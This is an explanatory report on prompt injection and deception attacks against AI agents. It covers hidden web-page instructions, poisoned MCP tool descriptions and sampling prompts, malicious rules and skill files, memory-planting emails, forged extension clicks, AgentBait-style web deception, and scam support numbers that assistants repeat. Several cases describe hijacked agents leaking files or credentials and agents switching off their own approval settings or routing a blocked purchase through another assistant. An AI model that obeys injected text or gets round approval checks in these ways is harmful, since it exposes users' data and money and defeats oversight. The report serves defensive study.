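# Attacks on AI agents that start when a user or a tool makes the first contact

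## Who makes the first contact, and why it matters

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop and reading what they return. The tools are ordinary programs and services, such as a web search, a browser, a mailbox or a command line. An agent can use them to book a flight, edit a file or send an email, which a plain chatbot cannot do. Almost all of these jobs require the agent to read text written by strangers, some of whom are attackers.

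Attacks on AI agents often start when the agent makes the first contact, unlike the phishing emails and unexpected phone calls that most people picture as online attacks. The attacker puts hostile text on a web page and waits. When an agent later fetches the page for a legitimate task, the text arrives in the reply to its request. Fraudsters do something similar to people in reverse social engineering, where they arrange for the victim to call them and ask for something.

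Who makes the first contact matters for deciding where to put a safeguard. An obvious place is just before the agent acts, where a check examines what it is about to send or change and stops it if it looks wrong. It is far from settled whether that is enough when the hostile material comes in through a channel that the agent itself opened.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the agent loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model builds a prompt from the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and a description of every available tool. The model then either writes a final answer or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the software runs it, appends the tool result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model writes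 a final answer, and a single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README file. The model requests the command that prints the README, the software runs it, and the text of the file becomes part of the prompt. This step is normal and necessary, because an agent cannot edit a file that it has not read. But if an outsider had added a sentence aimed at AI agents to that README, the sentence would now be in the prompt as well.

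The text would also stay in the prompt, because each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A page that the agent read at step three is still there at step thirty, unless the software has condensed the conversation to save space. The prompt also contains tool descriptions, some of which are written by outsiders. Users can connect Codex to other services through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of plugging tools into agents, and these servers supply the names and descriptions of their own tools.

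All of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, the integers that stand for fragments of text. Codex labels each message with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) and gives tool output its own type. But these labels work only as far as the model has learned to act on them.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre who signs as David C, compares the weakness with one in databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which ensures that the database engine never interprets the user's input as a command, whatever the input contains. A language model offers no such guarantee, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far.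 David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the system to approve it for interview, and the model may follow that instruction. On this account, developers may never be able to fix the flaw completely, only make attacks less likely to succeed and limit the damage.

The candidate's trick is an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in inbound content to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. Inbound content is everything the agent reads that its user or developer did not write, including tool results, tool descriptions and messages from outsiders. The attack is "indirect" because the attacker never types anything to the model.

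Earlier work had assumed that the person attacking the model was the person using it. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of planting prompts in material that an application was likely to retrieve. They showed that the attack worked on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion engines and on their own test applications. Bing Chat's sidebar in the Edge browser could read whatever page the user had open, and instructions on the page, invisible to the user, were enough to steer it. Greshake and colleagues compared processing untrusted text to running untrusted code. They also noted that an attacker might need to supply only a goal, since the model may generate the search queries and persuasive messages itself.

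Greshake and colleagues describe two kinds of harm, a distinction sometimes missing from later discussion. A hijacked model can misuse its tools, for example by reading a user's email and forwarding it. It can also manipulate the user through its answer, for example by recommending a scam site as trustworthy. They thought people might believe a search engine when they would doubt a phishing email.

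The problem shown in those old demonstrations still exists. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that security researchers soon changed the agent's behaviour with a few words hidden in a Google Doc. That December, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and grouped it with web scams.

Security engineers often break such an attack into a source, which lets the attacker influence the agent, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous under that influence. Course slides from UT Austin list emails, web pages, pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) and stale files among the sources, and the command line, the network and cloud services among the sinks. Their example is EchoLeak, in which a single email caused Microsoft Copilot to leak files. The list suits coding agents well,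 but its sinks don't include the answer on the user's screen. Harm through that answer is the second of the two directions Greshake and colleagues described.

### Reverse social engineering

Social engineering is deception that exploits people rather than software. *Social Engineering in Cybersecurity* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) presents an ontology of the field, a formal map of its concepts, that distinguishes forward and reverse strategies. In the forward strategy, the attacker contacts the target directly. In the reverse strategy, the attacker poses as someone legitimate or expert, then gets the target to make contact. In the paper's example, an attacker causes a network failure and poses as technical support. Employees who have lost their connection ask the attacker for help, and the attacker talks them into revealing a password or installing malicious software.

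According to *Social Engineering Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World vs. Cyberspace* (2022), an online attacker doesn't have to sabotage anything and only has to create the appearance of a fault, for instance with an advertisement that reports a missing plug-in and offers a malicious download as the remedy. Poisoned search results are a similar attack, but the attacker may not even have to invent a problem, because people who search for help already have one.

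*Reverse Social Engineering Attacks in Online Social Networks* (Irani, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2011) describes an even simpler version. The attacker forges an email from the system administrator with a telephone number to call in case of problems, then waits a couple of days. The email contains no request, so little in it would arouse suspicion. Anyone who later calls the number has a real problem and believes the person who answers is there to fix it.

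That caller is more trusting partly because people have learned to distrust unsolicited requests, and the caller doesn't think they have received one. The caller has also decided who the attacker is before the conversation begins, because people who ring a support desk already believe it is one. Another reason is reciprocity, which Wang and colleagues use to explain why a new employee gives a username and password to a false technician who has just repaired the network. The technician did the employee a favour before asking for anything. Irani and colleagues point out that a reverse attack can also bypass software filters against mass unsolicited contact, because the victims do the contacting.

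People repeat these claims with more confidence than the evidence supports. Irani and colleagues did show that large numbers of strangers will make the first contact. They used a Facebook account to look up more than 500,000 email addresses. Facebook treated a look-up as a sign of acquaintance and recommended the account to the people behind the addresses, and over 17,000 of them got in touch within nine months. In a controlled follow-up with five invented profiles and 50,000 targets for each, the most successful profile drew friend requests from 0.35% of its targets in a month and the least successful from 0.05%. On Friendster, another social network, their profiles visited people's pages, and the site notified the owners. Some owners visited the profiles in return, but very few wrote or sent a friend request.

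They attribute the difference to the pretext. A recommendation from Facebook gave people an excuse to write, and about a tenth of the messages mentioned it, whereas a visit to someone's page is no reason to strike up a friendship. This explanation seems right, and it is the most useful finding for what follows. But the experiments did not test whether victims who make the first contact then give away more than those who receive a cold call. It is reasonable to argue that they trust the attacker more, but the study did not measure this.

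Irani and colleagues also distinguish direct bait, which the victim sees firsthand, from mediated bait, which an intermediary picks up and passes on, often in another form. Their intermediary was a recommendation system. An AI assistant that finds a false telephone number on a web page and includes it in its answer plays the same role, probably with a better pretext, since the user asked for the number.

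OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classifies prompt injection as a type of social engineering, and its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering more than crude commands to override instructions. Boots (2026) studies deliberate deception of AI agents in *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*. An attacker may well try an official-sounding title or an appeal to an earlier promise on an agent, but Boots warns against inferring that the agent experiences trust, embarrassment or obligation as a person would.

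The structure of the attack carries over to language models much better than the psychology of the grateful employee, which is a poor guide to how a model behaves. The attacker sends nothing unsolicited, so a filter on unsolicited messages does not catch the attack. The hostile text arrives in the reply to a request, mixed with information the task needs, so the agent cannot refuse to read it without giving up the task. The psychology still applies to the human user, who asked a question, received an answer and has no particular reason to doubt it.

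(The term has a second use. *The Invitation Trap* (2026) speaks of "proactive reverse social engineering" where a compromised model nudges its own user into triggering a hidden backdoor. In that case the model is the deceiver. In the attacks at issue here it is the target, or the go-between.)

### Four ways an exchange can start

Attackers also approach agents directly. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tests agents against a second language model that plays an impostor. The impostor builds trust, introduces the topic and then raises the pressure. If urgency fails, it may switch to emotional appeals. An attacker in a live conversation can see each refusal and adapt to it. An attacker who plants text on a page usually cannot do this, but does not need to find the victim, and the same page can deceive every agent that reads it.

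At the opposite extreme, an MCP server can notify Codex in the middle of a conversation that its list of tools has changed, without any request from the user's side. Bolin describes this as a performance problem, because acting on the notice can make the next model call require more computation. It also matters for security, because the new tool descriptions are new text for the model to read.

| Who starts the exchange | How the hostile content arrives | Example |
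|---|---|---|
| Attacker (comparison case) | In a message to the agent | An impostor chats with the agent, gains its cooperation and presses for a money transfer |
| User | In the help that the user asked for | A traveller asks for an airline's support number and gets a fraudster's |
| Agent | In a page or document that the agent fetches for its task | In Fortune's example, hidden text on a web page directs an agent to share the user's emails |
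| Tool | In something a connected service sends unprompted | A server changes its list of tools mid-conversation, and the new descriptions contain instructions |

This report covers the other three rows, and the attacker's row is included for contrast. Some real cases don't fit neatly into one row. An attacker sends an email unasked, as in ordinary phishing, but the agent may open the mailbox because its user wanted a summary, and the message then comes in as a tool result like any other. Greshake and colleagues called this active delivery, as opposed to passive delivery, in which the instructions are placed on a web page. They also described attacks that users deliver themselves, by copying text with hidden instructions from an attacker's site and pasting it into a chatbot.

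### The airline example

In the example used throughout, a user asks an assistant to find an airline's support number and get a refund for a booking. The assistant searches the web and opens a page that turns out to be hostile. The exchange began with the user's request and continued when the assistant opened the page. From here, it can go wrong in three ways.

The assistant repeats a false support number from a page it reads. The user calls the number, and a human fraudster takes over. A false statement on the page is enough for this to happen, without an injected instruction.

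(b) The assistant enters the booking details on a fraudulent refund form. The user wanted a refund, and filling in a form is a normal way to get one, so the step looks like part of the job.

(c) The assistant emails the user's files to a stranger, which the request didn't call for. The page must have contained an instruction, and the assistant must have had access to both the files and a mailbox.

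An outbound action is a tool call that sends data to a system outside the agent or changes something in that system. The form and the email both qualify, but the answer shown to the user does not, so a check on outbound actions has nothing to examine in (a).

Defenders can intervene at four places, and David C's advice touches on all of them. An action check examines each proposed outbound action and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. Inbound screening classifies, cleans or blocks incoming content before the model reads it. Developers can train the model itself to prioritize genuine instructions over text in the data that merely looks like an instruction. The fourth place is the link between origin and action, where the system records where each piece of data came from (its provenance) and uses that record to decide what the agent may do, so that an agent working through a stranger's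 email has no more privileges than the stranger would.

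## Attacks through the tools an agent calls, and tools that call the agent

The hostile page in the airline example has no effect until the assistant opens it. The attacker has to place content where an agent will look, and the agent has to select it over other content. The content then has to enter the model's context and change what the model does next. The attack can fail at any of these stages, and a defender can choose which one to block.

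Yang, Na and Choi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, ran the whole sequence against the deployed ChatGPT service, using invented personal data. They wrote a blog page that looked harmless in a browser. In their scenario, the victim finds the page through a search engine and asks the chatbot to summarise it. The page's styling hid some text from human readers, and this text sent the agent to a second page containing a jailbreak (text meant to make a model do what it was trained to refuse). The agent then opened a third web address with the victim's date of birth in it. The server log shows all three requests within five seconds.

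When an agent opens a web page, the address it requests goes to whoever runs the server, so opening the page sends out any private data in the address. An action check that treats page views as harmless would have allowed this attack.

Yang and colleagues demonstrated the full leak as a proof of concept and did not measure how often it works, but they did measure the injection on its own. A page that recast the conversation so far as an example for the model to imitate succeeded in 121 of 168 attempts. An older trick, which makes the user's task look already finished, succeeded in 4 of 136. The same chatbot can therefore look nearly immune or badly exposed, depending on which attack a tester tries. The better technique requires the attacker to predict roughly what the user will ask, but a request like "summarise this page" is easy to predict.

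### How the attacker gets selected

In that scenario the victim picked the page, but often the agent picks, and then the attacker has to get it to choose their option over honest ones. The most detailed study of this stage is about how agents choose tools. An agent with a large library of tools may not have room in its prompt for every description, so a program called a retriever first makes a shortlist, and the model chooses from that.

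*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolHijacker, an attack on both steps of tool selection. In the first step, a retriever converts the user's request and each tool's document (mainly its name and description) into vectors, and keeps the k documents whose vectors are most similar to the request's. In the second, the model reads the request alongside those k descriptions and chooses one tool. Shi and colleagues therefore write the malicious description in two parts, one to get the tool's document retrieved and one to get the model to choose the tool.

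They assume that the attacker cannot see the real library, the retriever, the model or the wording of users' requests. The attacker builds stand-ins for all of them and searches for the description that maximises

(1/m) · Σᵢ 1[ E(qᵢ, Top-k(qᵢ; D ∪ {d})) = d ]

Here q₁ to qₘ are practice requests, D is the practice library and d is the malicious tool's document. Top-k gives the shortlist, and E is the stand-in model's choice from it. The bracket equals 1 when the model picks d and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the share of practice requests for which it picks the malicious tool.

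The part that gets the tool onto the shortlist can be innocent. In one version of the attack, a language model writes a general description of a tool that would handle the practice requests. Honest developers write similar descriptions to help people find their products.

With Llama-3.3-70B as the stand-in and GPT-4o as the target, GPT-4o selected the malicious tool 96.43% of the time on MetaTool, a benchmark for tool selection, and the tool's document reached the shortlist every time. The defences performed poorly. Under StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, one version of the attack still succeeded 99.71% of the time. A detector that flags improbable-looking text missed 85.71% of the descriptions from that version, probably because they read like normal prose.

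These figures assume that the attacker's tool is already in the library. That is plausible for an agent that draws on an open marketplace, but much less so for a company assistant with a dozen approved connections. The study also stops once the agent has chosen the tool, so it does not measure any later harm. Still, it would be hard for an action check to catch the attack at this stage, because calling a weather tool to answer a question about the weather looks normal.

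### What carries the hostile text

Web pages remain the simplest way to deliver an attack, since anyone can publish one. Zenity, a security company, presented an attack on OpenAI's Atlas browser at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. According to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, the researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter through a link on X. Hidden instructions on the linked page made the agent open the user's logged-in WhatsApp session and message every contact. The message invited each recipient to sign up for the same newsletter, so the attack could spread from one user to the next.

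Zenity's hidden text mixed the user's genuine request with the attacker's and included a false claim that the agent was working in a test environment with fake WhatsApp users. In another experiment, OpenAI's safeguards stopped Atlas from completing a purchase on Amazon, but they didn't stop it from asking Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to complete the purchase, and Rufus did.

Zenity had reported its findings to OpenAI in January, and OpenAI said it had since strengthened Atlas's protections. By the time of the talk, OpenAI had also announced that it would retire Atlas, according to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*.

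Emails and calendar invitations make attacks easier because outsiders can send them straight to where the agent will look. An assistant summarising tomorrow's appointments will read whatever is in the calendar, so a malicious invitation has little competition for being selected. In a Zenity demonstration described by SC Media, a malicious invitation led Perplexity's Comet browser to take over an entire PC in about five seconds. Comet could read and write files on the computer, a flaw that Perplexity has since fixed. Another invitation sent Microsoft's Copilot, in the Edge browser, to a site that ran malware. Google patched every flaw that Zenity reported in Chrome with Gemini. The other companies said that they could not reproduce some of the flaws, had seen them before or did not consider them worth fixing. These staged demonstrations show what an attacker can do, but not how often the attacks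 would work.

Shared files and code repositories give outsiders similar access. A coding agent reads documentation, source code comments, bug reports and proposed changes, and strangers write much of this on a public project. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, reviewed the published attacks without repeating the experiments. In one attack, an outsider files a bug report on a public project with hidden instructions that describe access to extra files as necessary for fixing the bug. A developer's agent reads the report through a GitHub connection that also gives it access to private repositories, and it leaks their contents.

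In another case they describe, GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, could edit its own settings file, including a setting that turned off requests for the user's approval. An instruction in a bug report could get Copilot to change that setting as part of a supposed fix, after which every command ran without confirmation. Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2025. An action check is of little use if the agent can turn it off, and in this case the edit that did so looked like routine configuration.

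Some repositories also contain a rules file, which tells coding agents how to behave in that project. When a developer downloads the repository and opens it in an AI editor, the editor loads the rules. In a test called AIShellJack, which Maloyan and Namiot summarise, researchers put 314 different attacks into such files and other outside resources. Data theft had the highest success rate, at 84%, and attempts to establish lasting access had the lowest, at 41%.

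Malicious instructions are also hard to detect in skill files. A skill is a package of instructions for a kind of task, such as preparing a certain type of report. In Claude Code, it is an ordinary text file that also lists the tools the agent may use. According to Maloyan and Namiot, nobody reviewed Claude Code skills before users installed them. Inbound screening usually looks for instructions in what should be only data, but a skill file is supposed to be full of instructions, so a screen has to judge whether a particular instruction is malicious, which is much harder. The user has also installed the skill on purpose, often because it was advertised as helpful.

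### Tool descriptions, which work before any call

A poisoned tool description can affect an agent before the agent calls any tool. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the sequence for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). When the program running the agent connects to a server, it requests a list of the server's tools and registers them. The tools' names and descriptions then go into the prompt so that the model can choose among them. If a user connects five servers and asks about the weather, the prompt may contain text from all five before the model does anything.

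Maloyan and Namiot describe a demonstration by the company Invariant Labs in which the description of an ordinary-looking data tool included an instruction that looked like documentation. It told the agent to read a file of cloud credentials before calling the tool and to include the contents in the call. An action check could still catch the theft if it scanned the call's contents and detected the credentials, but not if it only verified that the user had approved the tool.

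The poisoned tool may not need to run. Netskope's *Securing LLM Superpowers* (2025) describes "cross-server tool shadowing", in which one server's description influences how the agent uses another server's tool. The harmful call then goes to a legitimate service, such as the user's email account, and the activity log contains no call to the malicious server.

*MCP-SafetyBench* (2025), a collection of safety tests, distinguishes these attacks from injections in a tool's output and from the "rug pull", in which a tool changes after the user has approved it. The distinction is justified because a review at installation can catch a poisoned description but not a later change. The problem also affects commercial products. In July 2026 the security company PromptArmor found that connectors, the add-ons that link an assistant to outside services, often gain new functions in updates that the user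 does not control, according to Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026).

Scanning servers before installation has not solved this so far. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) sorted malicious-server attacks into 12 categories and tested a working example of each on several combinations of host program and model. All 12 proved practical, and existing scanners did not give enough protection.

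### Servers that ask the agent's model for an answer

Normally the agent calls a tool server and the server replies. MCP also has a feature called sampling, which lets the server send a prompt for the agent's model to complete. A tool that summarises files, for example, can have the agent's model write the summary, so it doesn't need its own model.

Unit 42 built a malicious server around this kind of tool and connected it to a widely used coding assistant that it did not name. The server summarised code as promised, but also added hidden text to the prompts. In one test, this text made the model write a story of about 1,000 words after the summary, at the user's expense. The user never saw the story because the assistant condensed the output before showing it. In another test, the model's reply contained an instruction that stayed in the conversation, and the assistant answered later questions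 in pirate speak. In the last test, the hidden text made the model use a file-writing tool on the user's computer. Unit 42 cautions that other programs may display such output differently, so their users might notice the story.

A sampling prompt from a server can carry the role "user", so an agent that has learned to prioritize its user over its tools may give the server's text the user's priority. The user may also be unable to tell where the prompt came from. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) examined three host programs, Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue, and found no visual sign in any of them that a prompt had come from a server.

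The protocol's maintainers have since decided to drop sampling. The Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) page marks it as deprecated in the version of 28 July 2026, so new software should not adopt it, but it will stay in the specification for at least another twelve months. The proposal, Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate roots sampling and logging*, mostly cites low adoption and the difficulty of implementing sampling correctly, though it also calls sampling the most security-sensitive of the three features it retires. Low adoption also means that Unit 42's attacks could reach fewer people than MCP's popularity would suggest.

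Sampling also works differently in the new version. A server could previously send the client (the part of the agent's software that talks to servers) a request of its own, but now it has to wait for a call. According to the announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), the server answers the call with a result that is marked as needing more input and contains its request. The client then repeats the original call with the answer attached. The embedded request reaches the same client code as before, according to the notes for programmers in Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*.

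Under the new version, a malicious server can no longer contact the client first, but it can submit the same prompt as soon as the agent calls it. The specification still only recommends that a person be able to refuse each sampling request, so a program can conform without offering that choice.

The new version also notifies clients of changes to the list of tools only if they have signed up for that type of notice. Developers can therefore easily stop new tool descriptions from arriving in the middle of a task, but an agent that never updates its list may miss legitimate changes.

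### Runs that start without the user

Many agents also start work on a schedule or in response to an event, such as a new email or bug report, without anyone asking at that moment and often with nobody watching. When an email starts the run, the user has already set up the agent to open it, so the attacker has little trouble getting the agent to read the email and can also choose when the run begins.

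The best evidence on such runs comes from MemGhost, a tool that writes malicious emails meant to plant a false note in an agent's long-term memory (The Hacker News, *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents*, 2026). The researchers trained MemGhost offline against a copy of a personal agent, much as Shi and colleagues used stand-ins. Each attack was a single email with no further exchange. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the note, did not mention it, and gave a different answer in a later session because of it.

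MemGhost did this in 87.5% of background runs against OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, with GPT-5.4 as the model. The rate was 71.4% against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and running on Sonnet 4.6. Success was generally lower when the user could see the agent's reply. The tests began with the email already in the inbox, so in real life a spam filter might stop some of these attacks.

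An attacker can also fake the event that starts a run. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, that the security company Manifold Security published in July 2026. The extension has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it did not check whether a click was genuine. Any other extension in the same browser could forge a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who had switched on the "Act without asking" mode, because Claude would then read the data silently.

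This attack needs no hostile text. It fakes the click that starts a legitimate built-in task, and the emails Claude reads are legitimate too, so screening incoming content finds nothing suspicious. A model that faithfully obeys its user is no safer, because as far as it can tell, the user asked for the task. The fix belongs in the ordinary software around the model, which has to verify who started the task. The attacker must first get an extension onto the victim's browser, which is a real obstacle, though people install extensions freely.

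Repairs of this kind can be hard to get right. In May another security company, LayerX, had shown that the same extension accepted instructions from any script running on the claude.ai site, including one inserted by another extension. Anthropic's patch added permission prompts for sensitive actions. According to AI Central's *Open Sesame!*, LayerX got around the patch within three hours by forcing the extension into "Act without asking" mode. Like the attack on Copilot's settings file, this one targeted the setting that controls approvals.

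### Deception without a command

Plain deception gives the agent false information rather than an injected command, and the agent does what would be sensible if the information were true. The false support number and the refund form in the airline example both work this way. A filter that searches for commands aimed at AI agents will find none on such a page. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages doesn't fully solve the problem either, because filling in a form always involves following its instructions.

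In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of deception in web agents, which operate a browser for the user. They named the attack AgentBait and tested it on five frameworks (Browser Use, Skyvern-AI, Agent-E, LiteWebAgent and SeeAct) with default settings and GPT-4o as the model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the success rates describe an earlier generation of agents.

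Each test page paired one of five inducements with one of four attacker goals. The inducements were a trusted identity, urgency, social proof ("90% of users have already completed this step"), a reward, and an extra step made to look like part of the task. The attacker wanted the agent to grant an unnecessary permission, download an untrusted file, disclose personal details such as an address, or disclose sensitive ones such as a card number.

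Wu and colleagues then varied how well the page fitted what the agent knew and what the user wanted. Environment consistency (α) is 0 if the inducement contradicts the agent's background information and 1 if it does not. For example, α is 0 if the agent knows its bank's real domain and the page shows a misspelled version. Intention consistency (γ) compares the attacker's goal with the user's. γ is −1 if the goals conflict, as when the user tells the agent to read product reviews without disclosing personal data and the page asks for a home address. It is 0 if the request seems to fit the task but asks for too much, such as a bank card number for a website membership. It is +1 if the request matches the task, such as an identity number for a job application that requires one.

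Wu and colleagues counted five of the six combinations as attacks. They created 500 tasks by using each of the five with all 20 pairings of inducement and goal in each of five settings (shopping, job applications, travel planning, surveys and email replies). An attack succeeded if the agent's log showed the harmful action, such as entering the test card number in the attacker's field.

| Does the page contradict what the agent knows? | How the attacker's goal relates to the user's | Average success |
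|---|---|---|
| Yes (α = 0) | Conflicts (γ = −1) | 53.4% |
| Yes (α = 0) | Seems to fit (γ = 0) | 72.4% |
| Yes (α = 0) | Matches (γ = +1) | 81.0% |
| No (α = 1) | Conflicts (γ = −1) | 55.4% |
| No (α = 1) | Seems to fit (γ = 0) | 75.2% |

The overall average was 67.5%, and the frameworks ranged from 62.6% to 72.0%. Attacks worked far better when the request resembled the user's task. But whether the page contradicted something the agent already knew made a difference of only two or three percentage points, so the agents mostly failed to use information they had that exposed the fraud.

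The most successful attacks were those that best fitted the user's task, which is a problem for a defence that checks actions against that task. Wu and colleagues also offer a defence module that intercepts actions. It compares the action with the task, and the page with the agent's background information.

The sixth combination (α = 1, γ = +1) is missing because Wu and colleagues do not count it as manipulation. Nothing contradicts what the agent knows, and the attacker's goal matches the user's, so they attribute any harm to the task itself. But the refund form in the airline example fits this combination if the user never told the assistant the airline's real web address. The form asks for booking details, which a refund requires, and the assistant has nothing to compare the site with. The 67.5% figure does not cover this form of the fraud, which may well be the most common.

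Among the inducements, the extra step (76.0%) and the trusted identity (75.8%) worked best, and urgency (62.6%) worked worst. When Wu and colleagues removed words such as "official", "government" and "bank" from the trusted-identity pages, success fell by 14.3%. On a course registration form with no persuasive wording, the agents still carried out the attacker's step 55.0% of the time. Wording that presented the step as part of registering for the same course raised this to 78.4%, and wording that named a different course lowered it to 48.4%. Persuasion helps, but the agents also seem to fill in whatever fields they find, and this may explain more of the result than persuasion does.

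The agents' built-in caution varied by type of attack. Attacks involving unnecessary permissions succeeded most often (80.9%), while those involving sensitive data succeeded least often (56.4%) and were refused most often. General warnings in a framework's prompt did little to prevent attacks. SeeAct's prompt tells the agent to stop when an action is harmful, but attacks still succeeded 65.6% of the time, about as often as against Browser Use.

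To test whether their results depended on simplified pages, Wu and colleagues added pop-ups to copies of pages from 26 real websites. The attack success rate fell by 12.4%, but many of the additional failures happened because the agents got lost, clicked the wrong element or crashed. Excluding these failures, the success rate stayed above 70%. A more capable agent would get lost less often, so it could be easier to deceive in practice unless it also refused more.

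Defenders can exploit the same weakness in agents that break into computer systems, as Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) showed in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*. An agent has to explore the machine it is attacking and read what it finds there, so the machine's owner can control what it reads. The owner can disguise valuable files, plant fake credentials that reveal an intruder who uses them, or lead the agent into an endless loop. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also induced agents to run untrusted code, which could give the defender access to the attacker's systems.

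Most of the 15 techniques exploit the model's biases, its limited memory and the way it breaks text into tokens, rather than relying on prompt injection. The techniques protected all 11 test machines without inside knowledge of the attacking agents. However, these were practice machines from hacking exercises, and an attacker who knew about the techniques could probably adapt the agent to avoid some of them.

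## Attacks that begin when a user seeks help

An assistant can lead its user to an attacker without taking any harmful action itself. The false support number in the airline example is the simplest case.

Fraudsters were planting such numbers long before AI assistants could repeat them. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* traces one number through near-identical scams back to at least November 2016. Ovide (2024), in *Don’t trust Google for customer service numbers. It might be a scam*, reported that a group of people who knew Google's search engine well took about 22 minutes to get a bogus business number displayed prominently in its results.

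### False support numbers

According to Aurascape, a security company that reported on the AI version of the scam in December 2025, the scammers first upload PDFs and snippets of HTML to government and university sites that they have broken into, and to popular WordPress blogs. They also fill YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews with airline names, phrases such as "customer care" and their own phone numbers, which takes no hacking because anyone can post a review.

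They then write the text so that an assistant will choose it. According to Gizmodo's account of Aurascape's full report, the pages match the wording of likely questions, give the answers in simple lists or question-and-answer pairs, and repeat the airline's name and the number several times. The attackers want the page to be the one source for the assistant's answer, whereas ordinary search spammers want a high place in a list of links. Marketers do the same for honest clients and call it "generative engine optimisation".

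When Aurascape's researchers asked an assistant (Perplexity, according to Gizmodo) for the official Emirates reservations number, it gave them a scam number and called it the official hotline. A question about booking a British Airways flight produced the same number. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with its search results, gave several false Emirates numbers along with step-by-step booking instructions. Anyone who called would have reached a call centre that tries to extract money and personal data.

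In all these cases the assistant worked as its developers intended, searching the web and reporting the results. Aurascape also found several cases in which the assistant gave the correct number but had drawn on pages that contained scam numbers, so a correct answer doesn't show that the assistant's sources were free of them.

Aurascape has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells products that monitor how companies use AI, and its announcement advises companies to monitor how their employees use AI. Gizmodo ran its own quick test and did not get a fake number. Perplexity refused to give any number for Emirates, even when pressed, and sent the reporter to the airline's website. Perplexity may have already reacted to the report, or its answers may just vary from one attempt to the next. A few failed attempts to get a fake number don't show that the earlier answers were rare.

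Aurascape appears to be wrong in believing that it found the first real campaign of this kind. ZeroFox's *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* (2025), whose report number dates it to July, describes the same method. Bullock's *SEO Poisoning* gives more detail. ZeroFox's analysts searched for a travel company's phone number, and one of the top results was a PDF with a fake number on a University of Michigan shared drive. They found dozens of similar files on university and government sites, and copies of the text on forums such as Goodreads. Google's Gemini repeated one of the numbers as genuine. ZeroFox is also a security vendor, but because the two companies' findings overlap, it is less likely that either has exaggerated the basic mechanism.

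The remedy depends on whether the false number is in the model or only on the web. In Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026), David Brumley of the security company Bugcrowd argues that models learn indiscriminately from bad data and cannot unlearn it. That may be true of numbers learned in training, but the documented cases look like retrieval, in which the assistant finds the page while preparing its answer. If so, deleting the page should solve the problem, though perhaps not quickly, because search engines keep copies of pages they have indexed.

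### What victims have lost

The best-documented victim is Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company in Las Vegas. According to The Washington Post's *Google’s AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025), he needed a shuttle to a cruise ship and could not find Royal Caribbean's number in its app. He searched Google and called a number that he said was highlighted in an AI Overview. The man who answered knew the prices and pickup points for Royal Caribbean's shuttles in Venice, and persuasively explained the fees Rivlin questioned. Rivlin agreed to pay $768. The next day, two bogus charges appeared on his card. He cancelled the card and got the charges reversed.

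The newspaper's reporter and Mike Blumenthal, an analyst of search behaviour, later found that Google and ChatGPT both gave the same number for other cruise lines, including Disney and Princess. Rivlin's memory of where he saw the number is therefore not the only evidence in this case.

The AI's contribution is less clear in other cases. The Free Press Journal's *Warning* (2025) describes a 65-year-old who lost over $3,000 after calling a number that Google's AI gave for Swiggy, a food delivery company that has no official helpline. But Tech Edition (2025) attributes the same loss simply to a Google search, so the number may have come from an ordinary link. Tech Edition also describes a fake Southwest Airlines number in an AI Overview. Fraudsters at that number allegedly tried to charge customers hundreds of dollars to correct a misspelt name on a ticket.

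The Points Guy's *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (2026) reports the largest single sum, an attempted charge of $4,500. In July 2026, Marcia Hannon needed to change a Swiss International Air Lines connection for six travellers in their seventies and eighties. The number on the tickets was disconnected, and she waited over an hour in the airline's online chat without moving up the queue. She then called a number she found through Google. The man who answered emailed her a card authorisation form with the airline's logo, and she signed it. American Express flagged the charge, which came from an unrelated marketplace, as suspicious. It alerted her and did not approve the payment. Hannon remembered only that Google had presented the number as valid, so it may not have come from an AI answer either.

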